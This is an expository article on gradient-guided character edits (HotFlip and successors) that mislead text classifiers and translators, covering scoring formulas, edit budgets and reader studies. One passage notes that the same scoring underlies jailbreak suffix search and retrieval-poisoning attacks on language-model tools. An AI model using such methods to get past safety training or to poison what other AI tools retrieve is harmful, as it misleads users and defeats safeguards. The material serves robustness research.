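# Gradient-guided character edits as attacks on text classifiers and translation models

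## Models that read characters, and what an attacker with the gradient can see

A gradient-guided character edit changes one or a few letters of a text so that a neural network gives a wrong answer. The attacker uses the network's derivatives to choose the change. Researchers call the altered text an adversarial example. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gives the best-known illustration, an attack on a network that sorts news stories into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. The network labelled a sentence about the hundredth birthday of Soweto, "in a mood of optimism", as World with 57% confidence. When "mood" was changed to "mooP", it labelled the sentence Sci/Tech with 95% confidence. A story about the British politician Gordon Brown went from World at 75% to Business at 94% when "opposition" became "oBposition". These are showcase examples, and the network's confidence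 in the first label was low even before the edit. Still, hardly any reader would change their mind about either story's topic because of one odd capital.

### The loss, its gradient and the one-hot vector

This kind of classifier outputs a probability for each class. Its loss, written $J(x, y)$ for a text $x$ with correct answer $y$, measures how wrong that output is. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. When the classifier gives World 57%, the loss is $-\ln 0.57$, about 0.56. After the edit, it gives World at most 5%, so the loss is at least $-\ln 0.05$, about 3.0.

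The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each network parameter and each input value. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly and everything else stayed fixed. Backpropagation computes all the slopes in one backward pass, from the output to the input. Training uses the slopes for the parameters to adjust them so that the loss falls. An attacker leaves the parameters unchanged and uses the slopes for the input to look for a change to the input that makes the loss rise.

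Following the gradient is easy with images because a pixel can become slightly brighter, but a letter can't change slightly. *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2017) tried the standard image method on a character-level classifier of encyclopedia entries, moving every input value by the same small amount in the direction given by the sign of its slope. This changed the class of an entry about a Suzuki motorcycle from Means of Transportation to Company, but the text now began "bgaaeaTheaSuzukicDR-Z400aisaaadualepurposec".

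The gradient becomes usable through the one-hot vector, a list with one entry per character of the alphabet, 1 for the character present and 0 elsewhere. The letter c is (0, 0, 1, 0, …, 0). Most networks then replace this long list by an embedding, a shorter list of learned numbers (25 per character in HotFlip). In code that step is a table lookup, and a lookup has no slope. But it gives the same result as a matrix multiplication, as Ebrahimi (2018), in *Robustness of Neural Networks for Discrete Input*, spells out. If $x$ is the one-hot vector, $W$ the table with one row per character, and $w$ the embedding, then

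$$w = xW, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial w}\,W^{\top}.$$

The second equation uses the chain rule to carry the slopes back from the embedding to the one-hot vector. This gives the attacker a slope for every character of the alphabet at every position, including characters that do not currently appear at that position. For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, one backward pass produces 14,000 slopes.

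Each slope measures how fast the loss would rise if a position held slightly more of a character such as "P". Real text can't hold a fraction of a character, so changing "mood" to "mooP" replaces the whole "d" at once. The slopes therefore give only a first-order estimate of the edit's effect, meaning the change in loss that would follow if the model were linear near the current text.

Liang and colleagues misspelled "film" as "flim" in an entry about a comedy, and the classifier went from Film at 99.6% to Company at 99.0%. At the second letter, the slope of the loss for Company was about +4.6 for "i" and −1.7 for "l", so removing the "i" and adding an "l" should each push the text towards Company. The slopes of the loss for Film also favoured this swap, but they were tiny (−0.019 for "i" and 0.007 for "l"), as one would expect, because a class's loss is almost flat when it already has 99.6%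 of the probability.

All of this assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or nothing of the model at all. Ebrahimi treats white-box damage as an upper bound on what a black-box attacker could do. This is right in principle, since a white-box attacker can try any edit that a black-box attacker can. In practice, gradients only estimate the effect of an edit and nobody searches every combination of edits, so the measured damage may fall below the true upper bound. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) conceded early on, in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, that real outsiders rarely have the parameters, but this objection matters little to developers testing their own models.

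### Inside the CharCNN-LSTM

The network in the HotFlip example is a CharCNN-LSTM. Kim, Jernite and colleagues (2015) built the original in *Character-Aware Neural Language Models* to predict the next word of a sentence. Most neural language models of the time stored one vector for each word in a fixed list and used a single "unknown" entry for all other words. Related words such as "eventful" and "uneventfully" had separate vectors with no built-in relation, so the vectors of rare words were poor. The problem is worst in languages with rich morphology, where one word takes many forms. In samples of a million words each, Kim and colleagues counted 46,000 different words but only 101 different characters for Czech, and 62,000 words but only 62 characters for Russian.

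The small character-based model for Czech reached a perplexity of 401, against 503 for a comparable model with a word table. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word, so lower is better. In English, the large character-based model roughly matched the best existing model, 78.9 to 78.4, with 19 million parameters instead of 52 million.

Their worked example is the word "absurdity". The network looks up an embedding for each letter and lines the embeddings up as the columns of a matrix $C$, with an extra column at each end to mark where the word starts and stops. Then comes the convolution. A filter $H$ is a small matrix, $w$ columns wide, which slides along $C$. At each position $i$ the network multiplies the filter with the columns beneath it entry by entry, adds up the products and a constant $b$, and squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1:

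$$f[i] = \tanh\big(\langle C[*,\, i:i+w-1],\, H\rangle + b\big).$$

A filter of width three gives a high value wherever a certain kind of three-letter sequence occurs. Kim and colleagues had expected the filters to detect morphemes, the meaningful parts of words, but the sequences mostly did not correspond to any. Max-over-time pooling keeps the highest value, $y = \max_i f[i]$, and discards the other values and the position of the maximum. Each filter contributes one number, so words of any length produce lists of the same length, with 12 numbers in the illustration and 1,000 in the HotFlip classifier, whose filters were all six characters wide. Any word spelled in the model's alphabet, including "mooP", can be represented this way, so none is out of vocabulary.

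The list $y$ then passes through one or two highway layers, each of which computes

$$z = t \odot g(W_H y + b_H) + (1 - t) \odot y, \qquad t = \sigma(W_T y + b_T).$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, $g$ sets negative numbers to zero, and $\sigma$ maps each number into the range from 0 to 1. The gate $t$ controls how much of each entry the layer recomputes, and the rest passes through unchanged. (Ebrahimi's dissertation swaps $g$ and $\sigma$ in the formula, which would let $t$ exceed 1, so it would no longer be a gate.) These layers seem to turn spelling into something closer to meaning. In Kim and colleagues' large model, the nearest neighbours of "you" were "your", "young", "four" and "youth" before these layers, and the nearest was "we" after them.

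The output of the last highway layer is the word vector. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the word vectors in order and carries a memory cell from word to word. Three more gates control how much of the new word enters the cell, how much of the old content stays, and how much of the cell's content passes into the hidden state, a running summary of the text so far.

To turn this model into a classifier, Ebrahimi and colleagues took the hidden state after the last word, which had 500 numbers, and added one dense layer. The layer multiplies those numbers by a matrix to produce four scores, one per class, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities. They trained the whole network on AG's News, which has 120,000 training stories and 7,600 test stories.

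Every step from the one-hot vectors to the four probabilities has a derivative, which is all the attacker needs. However, max pooling passes the gradient back only to the window with the highest value. A letter outside that window gets a gradient of zero from that filter, even if changing the letter would give another window the highest value. With 1,000 filters, few letters get zero from all of them, but this is one reason the estimated change in loss can differ from the true change.

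### From classifier to translator

The same front end works in a translation system. Costa-jussà and Fonollosa (2016), in *Character-based Neural Machine Translation*, replaced an existing translator's table of source-word vectors with Kim and colleagues' convolution and highway layers. In the rest of the model, an encoder runs over the source words and computes a hidden state for each, and a decoder produces the translation word by word. Before each word, the decoder forms a weighted average of the encoder's states. The network recomputes these weights, called attention, at every step, so the decoder can draw on different source words each time.

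Such a system takes characters as input but outputs words from a fixed list. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, used a version with LSTMs to translate TED talk transcripts from French, German and Czech into English. The output lists contained 49,000 to 69,000 words.

The usual score for a translation is BLEU, which measures overlap with a human reference. Suppose the reference is "the cat sat on the mat" and the system writes "the cat sat on a mat". Five of its six words occur in the reference, three of its five word pairs, two of its four triples and one of its three runs of four. BLEU is the geometric mean of these four shares, here

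$$\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\cdot\tfrac{3}{5}\cdot\tfrac{2}{4}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.54,$$

or 54 on the customary scale of 0 to 100. Outputs shorter than the reference incur a penalty, and in practice one pools the counts over a whole test set. One wrong article out of six words costs almost half the score, so values in the twenties and thirties were respectable for the systems of 2016 to 2018. Costa-jussà and Fonollosa's character encoder raised BLEU from 20.6 to 22.1 for German to English and from 17.2 to 20.2 for English to German, in both cases after the same repair of unknown words.

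BLEU counts matching words and doesn't measure how much a mistake matters. Against the reference "good morning", the outputs "attack them" and "fish bicycle" get the same low score.

### From nonsense reviews to chosen letters

By Ebrahimi's account, the first white-box attack on text was by Papernot and colleagues in 2016. They attacked an LSTM that classified film reviews by replacing whole words. Their method replaces a word with the one from a 10,000-word dictionary whose embedding lies closest to the direction the gradient favours, and repeats this with other words until the classification changes. Changing about 9 words in reviews of about 71 made the classifier misclassify all 2,000 reviews, though it had been trained on those same reviews. The altered reviews also read badly. For example, "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" became "Excellent wouldn't rent this one…".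 Papernot and colleagues left grammar to future work.

A year later, Liang and colleagues got more readable texts by using the gradient to decide where to edit and which words to borrow, but not which letter to substitute. They used it to find "hot" characters, those with the largest gradients, and from these the phrases that mattered most for a class. People then did much of the remaining work, inserting a telling word, removing an inessential one, or looking up a common misspelling in a published collection, which is where "flim" came from. Inserting the word "historic" into an entry on the Uganda Securities Exchange changed its classification from Company at 99.7% to Building at 88.6%.

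Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, misspelled source text without using gradients and tested three translation models on it. The first, charCNN, has the character encoder described above. The second, char2char, comes from *Fully Character-Level Neural Machine Translation without Explicit Segmentation* (2016) and reads and writes single characters. The third, Nematus, is a subword model, which cuts text into pieces from a fixed list. An algorithm builds this list by starting from single characters and repeatedly adding the most frequent sequences in the training data.

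Their natural noise consists of real human errors, which they gathered from Wikipedia revisions and from the writing of language learners. Wherever the collection held an error for a word, they put it in, which affected about 40% of the words in the German test set. The synthetic kinds are simpler. Keyboard noise replaces one letter of each word by a neighbour on the keyboard ("noise" to "noide"). Swap noise exchanges two adjacent inner letters ("nosie"). Random noise shuffles either the inner letters ("nisoe") or the entire word ("iones"). For German to English, Belinkov and Bisk report these BLEU scores:

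| System | Clean text | Natural | Swap | Keyboard | Whole word shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 34.8 | 14.0 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| char2char | 30.0 | 12.7 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Nematus | 34.2 | 10.7 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Ordinary human misspellings cut each system's score by more than half, and one wrong key per word left very little of it. Kim and colleagues had hoped for roughly the opposite. Their model had placed the unseen word "looooook" next to "look", which they took as a promising sign for noisy text. However, the synthetic tests add a lot of noise. Keyboard noise alters every word, and swap noise alters every word of four letters or more. A system that fails on such a text might still cope with one typo per sentence.

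In HotFlip, Ebrahimi and colleagues used the gradient to choose the position and the new letter together, aiming to do the most damage with a limited number of changed characters. In 2018, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou applied the method to translation models and added swaps to the possible edits. They also gave the attacker more specific goals than a low BLEU score, such as removing or replacing a chosen word in the output. Their motivating example was a 2017 error in which Facebook's translator confused two words one character apart and rendered an Arabic "good morning" as "attack them", which led to a wrongful arrest.

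None of these networks is a leading system any more. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that most participants in the 2025 round of the field's main translation contest used large language models. The best system overall was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has since been superseded. The scores from 2016 to 2018 therefore tell us little about how a current translator would handle the same edits. Odd spelling is still a problem, though. On specialised test suites in the same contest, even the top systems struggled with non-standard input.

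## Setting the rules: which edits are allowed and whether readers still understand

If an attacker rewrites a football report as a banking report, the classifier should change its answer. So before running an attack that tries to make a classifier answer wrongly, a tester has to decide which edits to allow, how many, and how much of the meaning must survive. These choices can matter more than the attack's search method. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) took a published attack that replaces words with synonyms, kept its search method, and tightened its rules on meaning and grammar to match human judgement. Its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. The attack had seemed better than an older one, but when both followed the same rules, the older attack's search method did better.

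Morris and colleagues count attacks that misspell words as preserving meaning, as long as readers can correct the misspellings. Whether readers can do so depends on which edits the rules allow.

### Which edits, and how many

HotFlip allows flips, insertions and deletions, and the later translation attacks add swaps. A flip can use any character in the model's alphabet, so the attacked texts contain words like "Is\ands" that hardly anyone would type by accident. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same four kinds of edit with tighter limits. A letter can be replaced only by its neighbour on the keyboard of that language, and two letters can trade places only if different hands type them. English readers judged 10 of 15 such sentences natural on average, against 4.8 of 15 when the edits ignored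 the keyboard. The language models also performed better on the keyboard-like typos, possibly because their training data contained similar ones. Unrestricted flips are therefore better suited to finding the worst case, while keyboard-based edits better show how a model handles ordinary users' typos.

Whether to allow edits to numbers is a separate decision. Zhao and colleagues never edit numerals or number words such as "three", because a changed quantity changes the question, and a wrong answer then tells us little about robustness to typos. HotFlip has no such exclusion. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) tested LLaDA, a language model, on 400 school maths problems. The model solved 76.5% of them when the words contained real human misspellings and the numerals stayed intact, but only 37% when swaps could also change the numerals. The paper attributes the difference to the numerals, though the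 two kinds of noise differ in other ways too.

A seemingly minor restriction on edits can determine whether an attack succeeds. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) raised their success rate at causing misclassification against one defence from 0.96% to 98.09% just by no longer limiting edits to lowercase English letters.

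The budget caps the number of edits. In HotFlip it is 10% of the characters in the document. In the translation paper it is 20% for attacks that choose their edits one after another, and one edit per word for a faster attack that edits all words at once. Zhao and colleagues also test a rate of 10%, but of words rather than characters. In a story of 200 characters and about 33 words, that is three typos, while HotFlip allows up to 20 edits.

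HotFlip usually needs fewer edits than its budget allows. It changed 4.18% of the characters on average, or about eight edits in a story of that length, to get a wrong answer with at least 50% confidence. In his dissertation, Ebrahimi also allowed only one edit per word to speed up the search. This helps readers too, since eight wrong letters are easier to read when spread over eight words than when packed into one. The attacks that target a chosen word in a translation have no such limit, and some make many edits to a single word.

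### Counting changed positions or counting edits

Ebrahimi and colleagues describe a text after $r$ search steps as lying within an $L_0$ distance of $r$ from the original. This distance is the number of positions at which two texts differ. It works for flips, but an insertion moves every letter after it. The CharCNN-LSTM gives each word its own row of slots and fills the unused ones with a padding symbol. Here is what happens when someone types an "x" before "markets":

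| Slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | m | a | r | k | e | t | s | (padding) |
| After | x | m | a | r | k | e | t | s |

One extra keystroke has changed all eight slots. The shift stops at the end of the word only because the next word has its own row. In a model that reads the text as one long row of characters, the rest of the text would shift too.

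Levenshtein distance avoids this problem. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another, so "markets" and "xmarkets" are at distance 1. Write $|S|$ for the length of a text $S$ and $S_{2:}$ for $S$ without its first character. Then

$$d(S,S')=\begin{cases}|S| & \text{if } S' \text{ is empty,}\\ |S'| & \text{if } S \text{ is empty,}\\ d(S_{2:},S'_{2:}) & \text{if the first characters agree,}\\ 1+\min\{d(S_{2:},S'),\; d(S,S'_{2:}),\; d(S_{2:},S'_{2:})\} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

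The three terms in the last line stand for deleting the first character, inserting one before it, and replacing it. In Abad Rocamora and colleagues' examples, "Helo", "Hallo" and "Helloo" are at distance 1 from "Hello", and "Haloo" is at distance 2. They call a model $k$-robust at a text if its prediction stays the same for every text within Levenshtein distance $k$ of it.

The choice of measure changes what a robustness claim covers. With an alphabet of 70 characters, replacing one character can turn a 200-character text into 13,800 others. If the one edit can also be an insertion or deletion, the total roughly doubles to about 28,000. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) point out in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* that many methods for proving robustness assume inputs of fixed length, so their proofs cover replacements but not insertions or deletions. The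 translation attacks create a smaller mismatch by counting a swap as one edit, although its Levenshtein distance is 2. Ten permitted edits can therefore take a text to a distance of up to 20 from the original.

Neither measure accounts for readability. One of the translation attacks edited an 81-character German sentence meaning that war is no longer a competition between states. A 20% budget allows 16 edits to a sentence of that length. The attack turned "Wettbewerb" (competition) into "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt", a Levenshtein distance of 14, which is within the budget even though no reader could recover the word.

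### The rule against known words

A single edit can also change a word's meaning while leaving the text readable. If the German "nacht" (night) becomes "nackt" (naked), a model that outputs "nude" has translated correctly. Ebrahimi and colleagues use this example to justify allowing an edit only if the new word is not in the vocabulary. They apply this rule to both classifiers and translation models. It excludes many edits that change the meaning of the text.

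However, the vocabulary is finite and can omit real words. HotFlip's examples include "ships" turned into "hips". In Ebrahimi's dissertation, a German news sentence quotes a spokesman in "Kiew" (Kyiv), and the attacked version changes this to "Kiel", a port in northern Germany. A good translator should write "Kiel", but anyone scoring its output against the original reference would mark it wrong.

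The rule also allows edits that make numbers unreadable. "3000" demonstrators became "s000", and a baseball player was due for surgery "within the next \0 days". Neither string is a known word, so both edits are allowed, but nobody can tell from the string what the number was. The rule also doesn't limit how much a word can be changed. A badly mangled word such as "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt" is allowed because it is even less likely to be on the list.

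Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, combined a similar rule with a much narrower set of edits. Their attacker could only swap adjacent letters inside a word, as in "Puorquoi" for "Pourquoi", and the result had to be an unknown word. If no swap worked, the attacker repeated the last letter. They compared this with an attack that could replace a word with any other word. Both attacks changed three words per sentence. To measure how much of the French source survived, they used chrF, which scores the overlap in short character sequences from 0 to 100.

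For an LSTM translator with a fixed word list, the swap rule raised the similarity of the edited source to the original from 74.3 to 86.6. The attack still did almost as much damage to the English output, lowering its chrF score by 23.6% with the rule and 25.6% without it. The rule weakened the attack more on a subword model, where the score fell by 19.8% instead of 27.0%. A tester can therefore keep the source text much closer to the original and still find serious failures, at least in translators of that period.

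### Whether readers still understand

Ebrahimi and colleagues argue that readers can very probably still infer the meaning after a few character changes, and cite a 1976 work by Rawlinson. The dissertation illustrates this with the well-known internet text that begins "Aoccdrnig to a rscheearch at Cmabrigde". But that text only reorders the letters within each word, whereas HotFlip mostly replaces letters.

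Swapping letters affects readability differently from replacing them. Mirault and Grainger (2021), in *Single Word Reading in the Real World*, showed people road signs in a driving simulation and asked whether each sign was a real word. People found "Hihgway" harder to reject than "Hifpway", which suggests that swapped letters leave more of the original word intact. The position and shape of the changed letters also matter. In the model of letter perception in *A compositional neural code in high-level visual cortex can explain jumbled word reading*, "OFRGET" is further from "FORGET" than "FOGRET" is, and "FORXET" is further than "FORCET". HotFlip can edit the first letter ("Alps" to "llps") and choose a replacement that looks nothing like the original letter.

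*Reading without spaces* describes an eye-tracking study by Rayner and colleagues in which people read sentences with jumbled letters, such as "The boy cuold not slove the probelm", fairly fluently. The jumbled text still took effort to read, as people looked at words for longer and went back more often.

HotFlip's human study provides more direct evidence. Ebrahimi and colleagues randomly picked 600 news items that the classifier had labelled correctly, 150 from each of the four classes, and attacked 300 of them. At least three crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then assigned a topic to each item. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean items and 85.71% on the attacked ones, a drop of 1.78 percentage points. The classifier's accuracy was 100% on the clean items and zero on the attacked ones, though only because of how the researchers selected them.

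This is good evidence that the edits rarely hide a story's topic. The exact size of the drop is less certain, because workers disagreed with the official label on about one clean item in eight and the paper gives no margin of error. The clean and attacked items were also different stories, so the comparison does not show whether the attack changed how workers labeled any given story.

Ebrahimi went through the workers' mistakes in chapter III of his dissertation and put most of them down to stories that could fit more than one topic. For four items, no worker chose the official label, and for each of these all the workers agreed on the same wrong one:

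| Attacked story | Workers' label | Official label |
|---|---|---|
| EU asks the US to clarify its position in a trade dispute | World | Business |
| Pacific islands object to a block on phone calls | World | Sci/Tech |
| The week's news in computer games | Sports | Sci/Tech |
| Odd things for sale on eBay, including a "P\museul" | Business | Sci/Tech |

The first two labels are reasonable for stories about international disputes, and the word "game" probably explains the third. In the fourth story, the attack damaged "PC museum", the only real hint of technology. Ebrahimi thinks it very likely that at least one worker would have labelled this story correctly without the edit. His reading of the other three is plausible, but it remains a guess because nobody labelled their clean versions. All four items in his table are attacked texts, which slightly weakens the view that the edits had almost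 nothing to do with the errors.

The study's main limitation is that it tested whether readers could identify a text's topic, which can stay clear after damage that would ruin a translation. One attacked story reports that the drinks company Diageo raised $2.26 billion "from its saln o. v9". Any reader can tell that this is business news, but not what Diageo sold. On the six-point scale that Michel and colleagues propose for comparing an edited sentence with its original, "the topic is the same but the meaning is different" scores 1, one step above the bottom. A text at that level could pass HotFlip's test. Correct labels also don't show how noticeable the edits are, as the survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) points out about studies of this type.

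A better study would ask people directly whether the changes preserve the meaning. Morris and colleagues do this on a scale from 1 to 5 and require an average of at least 4. Two well-known synonym attacks scored only 3.28 and 2.70. Morris and colleagues advise against asking how "similar" two texts are, because people may call sentences similar when a single word has reversed the meaning.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021) reports that people judged 94% of texts understandable and unchanged in meaning after mostly character-level edits. This is encouraging for character edits in general, but the participants saw the original text beside the edited one, which makes a damaged word much easier to decipher. The edits also did not come from an attacker searching for the most harmful letter.

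For attacks on a single word, the natural test would be to show readers only the edited sentence and ask them to write down the original word. Ebrahimi and colleagues report no reader study for their translation attacks, and they leave to future work which character changes harm intelligibility least. This gap matters most when the attacker aims to replace one chosen word of the translation, because the edits then tend to concentrate on the source word it translates.

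## Scoring every possible edit from one gradient

To find the most harmful of the 13,800 possible flips in a 200-character story, Ebrahimi and colleagues run the classifier once forward and once backward, rather than once for every flip. They then score each flip by subtracting one gradient value from another. The score is only a first-order estimate, so it ranks some flips in the wrong order.

### The score of a flip

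In "mood", the fourth slot holds the one-hot vector for "d". To get "mooP", take 1 away from the entry for "d" and add 1 to the entry for "P". A flip is therefore a vector that one adds to the text. If it replaces character $a$ by character $b$ in slot $j$, the vector is

$$v = \big(\vec 0,\ \ldots,\ (0,\ldots,-1,\ldots,1,\ldots,0)_j,\ \ldots,\ \vec 0\big),$$

with −1 at the entry for $a$, +1 at the entry for $b$, and zeros in every other slot. A Taylor expansion splits the true change in loss into parts:

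$$J(x+v) - J(x) = \nabla J(x)\cdot v + \tfrac{1}{2}\,v^{\top} H\, v + \ldots$$

The first part is the directional derivative, the slope of the loss in the direction of the flip. The second contains the matrix $H$ of second derivatives, which describe how the slopes themselves change along the way. HotFlip keeps the first part and drops the rest. Since $v$ has only two entries that are not zero, only two terms of the dot product survive. Write $s_j(c)$ for $\partial J/\partial x_j^{(c)}$, the slope for character $c$ in slot $j$. Then

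$$\text{score}(a \to b \text{ in slot } j) = s_j(b) - s_j(a).$$

A flip scores well if more of the new character would raise the loss, if more of the old one would lower it, or both.

The chain rule gives the same score in terms of embeddings. Let $W_c$ be the embedding of character $c$, and let $g_j$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding in slot $j$. Since $s_j(c) = W_c \cdot g_j$,

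$$\text{score}(a \to b \text{ in slot } j) = (W_b - W_a)\cdot g_j.$$

The same gradient $g_j$ applies to every character that could fill slot $j$, so even characters absent from the text get a score. A single matrix product of the slots' gradients with the embedding table gives all the slopes.

Attacks on newer models still use this formula. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) explain in *ADAPT* that *Greedy Coordinate Gradient*, a 2023 method for finding strings that get past a language model's safety training, uses the same estimate for whole tokens, the pieces of text such models read. *ImportSnare* (2025), which plants misleading documents for AI coding tools to retrieve, scores tokens by the gradient times the difference between the new and old tokens' embeddings. *CamoDocs* (2026), a similar attack on language models that look things up, drops the old embedding and ranks candidates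 by $W_b \cdot g_j$ alone. This gives the same order within one slot, because every candidate there replaces the same token, but comparing flips in different slots requires the full difference.

### Insertions, deletions and swaps

An insertion pushes the rest of the word one slot to the right, so Ebrahimi and colleagues treat it as a run of flips. Let $c_k$ be the character now in slot $k$, and let each word have $n$ slots with at least one slot of padding at the end. Inserting $b$ at slot $j$ puts $b$ there, and each later slot receives the character that stood just before it:

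$$\text{insert} = s_j(b) - s_j(c_j) + \sum_{k=j+1}^{n} \big[s_k(c_{k-1}) - s_k(c_k)\big].$$

In a deletion, each slot from $j$ onwards receives the character that stood just after it. Ebrahimi writes this out in his dissertation:

$$\text{delete} = \sum_{k=j}^{n-1} \big[s_k(c_{k+1}) - s_k(c_k)\big].$$

A swap takes two flips, one in each of the neighbouring slots:

$$\text{swap} = s_j(c_{j+1}) - s_j(c_j) + s_{j+1}(c_j) - s_{j+1}(c_{j+1}).$$

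The vectors for these edits differ in length. One flip contributes a −1 and a +1, so its vector has length $\sqrt{2}$, and a run of $N$ flips has length $\sqrt{2N}$. HotFlip divides each edit's score by its vector's length. Typing an "x" before "markets" changes eight slots, so HotFlip divides the insertion's score by 4, compared with about 1.4 for a single flip.

Dividing turns the score from an estimate of the total rise in loss into a measure of the rise per unit of distance, so a long run of flips scores well only if the loss rises steeply along it. If every edit counts the same, an attacker cares about the total rise, so the reason to divide is not obvious. Dividing may keep long runs from outranking single flips just because their scores add up many noisy slopes. For translation models, Ebrahimi and colleagues tried dividing by this length and by the sum of the absolute entries, and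 found that neither made much difference. Insertion was still the most common edit in Ebrahimi's German-to-English attacks, which he links to the large slopes that add up as the letters shift.

Ebrahimi and colleagues report that insertions and deletions take $n$ times as long to generate as flips, where $n$ is the largest number of characters allowed in a word. A flip needs one subtraction, while an insertion or deletion near the start of a word needs one for nearly every slot. Much of this extra time looks avoidable, because the sum in the insertion formula does not depend on the inserted character and is therefore the same for all 70 candidates at a given slot. A running total from the right-hand end of the word would give the sum for every slot in a single pass.

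### A worked example

Suppose an alphabet has only the letters a, d and t, and a toy model reads words of up to five slots. The word is "data", so the fifth slot holds padding. The embeddings are

$$W_a = (1,0), \quad W_d = (0,1), \quad W_t = (2,1), \quad W_{\text{pad}} = (0,0).$$

The model adds the embeddings up, counting the first two slots double: $h = 2w_1 + 2w_2 + w_3 + w_4 + w_5$. The correct output is (3, 0), and the loss is the squared distance from it, $J = (h_1 - 3)^2 + h_2^2$. (A classifier would use a logarithmic loss, but squares are easier to check by hand.)

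For "data", $h = (5, 3)$ and the loss is $4 + 9 = 13$. The gradient with respect to $h$ is $(2 \cdot 2,\ 2 \cdot 3) = (4, 6)$. Slots 3 to 5 receive this gradient unchanged, and slots 1 and 2 receive double. Multiplying by the embeddings gives every slope:

| Slot | Now holds | Gradient $g_j$ | Slope for a | Slope for d | Slope for t | Slope for padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d | (8, 12) | 8 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
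| 2 | a | (8, 12) | 8 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| 3 | t | (4, 6) | 4 | 6 | 14 | 0 |
| 4 | a | (4, 6) | 4 | 6 | 14 | 0 |
| 5 | padding | (4, 6) | 4 | 6 | 14 | 0 |

Replacing the "a" in slot 2 by "t" scores 28 − 8 = 20. Replacing the "d" in slot 1 by "t" scores 28 − 12 = 16. The slope for "t" is the same in both slots, and the scores differ only because the flips remove different letters. Here are all eight flips, with the losses one gets by running the model on each new word:

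| New word | Flip | Estimated change | True loss | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dtta | slot 2, a to t | +20 | 41 | +28 |
| tata | slot 1, d to t | +16 | 45 | +32 |
| datt | slot 4, a to t | +10 | 25 | +12 |
| ddta | slot 2, a to d | +4 | 25 | +12 |
| datd | slot 4, a to d | +2 | 17 | +4 |
| aata | slot 1, d to a | −4 | 17 | +4 |
| dada | slot 3, t to d | −8 | 9 | −4 |
| daaa | slot 3, t to a | −10 | 5 | −8 |

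The two orders agree except for two ties and the top of the table, where the estimate ranks "dtta" first but "tata" does more damage. The estimate also has the wrong sign for "aata".

The dropped term accounts for the whole difference. If a flip moves $h$ by $(\Delta_1, \Delta_2)$, the loss changes by exactly $4\Delta_1 + 6\Delta_2 + \Delta_1^2 + \Delta_2^2$, and the estimate includes only the first two terms. The flip to "tata" moves $h$ by (4, 0), for a true change of 16 + 16 = 32. The flip to "dtta" moves it by (2, 2), for a true change of 20 + 8 = 28. The loss initially rises faster in the direction of "dtta", but the flip to "tata" moves $h$ further, and the loss gets steeper along the way.

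Now insert a "t" at the front, which gives "tdata". All five slots change, and the formula adds up five differences:

$$(28-12) + (12-8) + (4-14) + (14-4) + (4-0) = 24.$$

This beats every flip. Dividing by the lengths drops the insertion to $24/\sqrt{10} \approx 7.6$, behind "dtta" at 14.1 and "tata" at 11.3. The true loss of "tdata" is 50, a rise of 37, so here the division demotes the most harmful of the nine edits. With other numbers, the division could just as well have helped.

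### How closely the estimate follows the true loss

For the translation paper, Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the estimate on the German test set of about 1,100 sentences. They made the highest-scoring flip in every word of a sentence at once, then compared the sum of the flips' scores with the true rise in loss, summed over the words of the translation. The Spearman correlation between the two was 0.61. This measure compares only the order of the values, and runs from −1 for opposite orders through 0 for unrelated ones to 1 for identical ones. If both quantities follow roughly a bell curve, the sentence with the higher estimate also has the higher true rise in about seven out of ten pairs of sentences.

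The estimates were also less spread out than the true rises, which Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute to the linear approximation. The toy example has the same pattern, with estimates from −10 to +20 and true changes from −8 to +32. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that the score is good enough for ranking edits, which is a weaker claim than saying it predicts how much damage they do.

Even for ranking, though, the test is indirect. An attacker wants to find the best of thousands of possible edits to one sentence, but the test compares different sentences, each after its best-scoring edits. Long sentences have more flips to add up and usually more output words that can go wrong, so both sums tend to grow with length. That alone would produce some correlation, and Ebrahimi and colleagues do not report a figure that controls for length. But the effect of a flip in every word at once is harder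 to predict than the effect of one flip, so the estimate might do better on single edits than 0.61 suggests.

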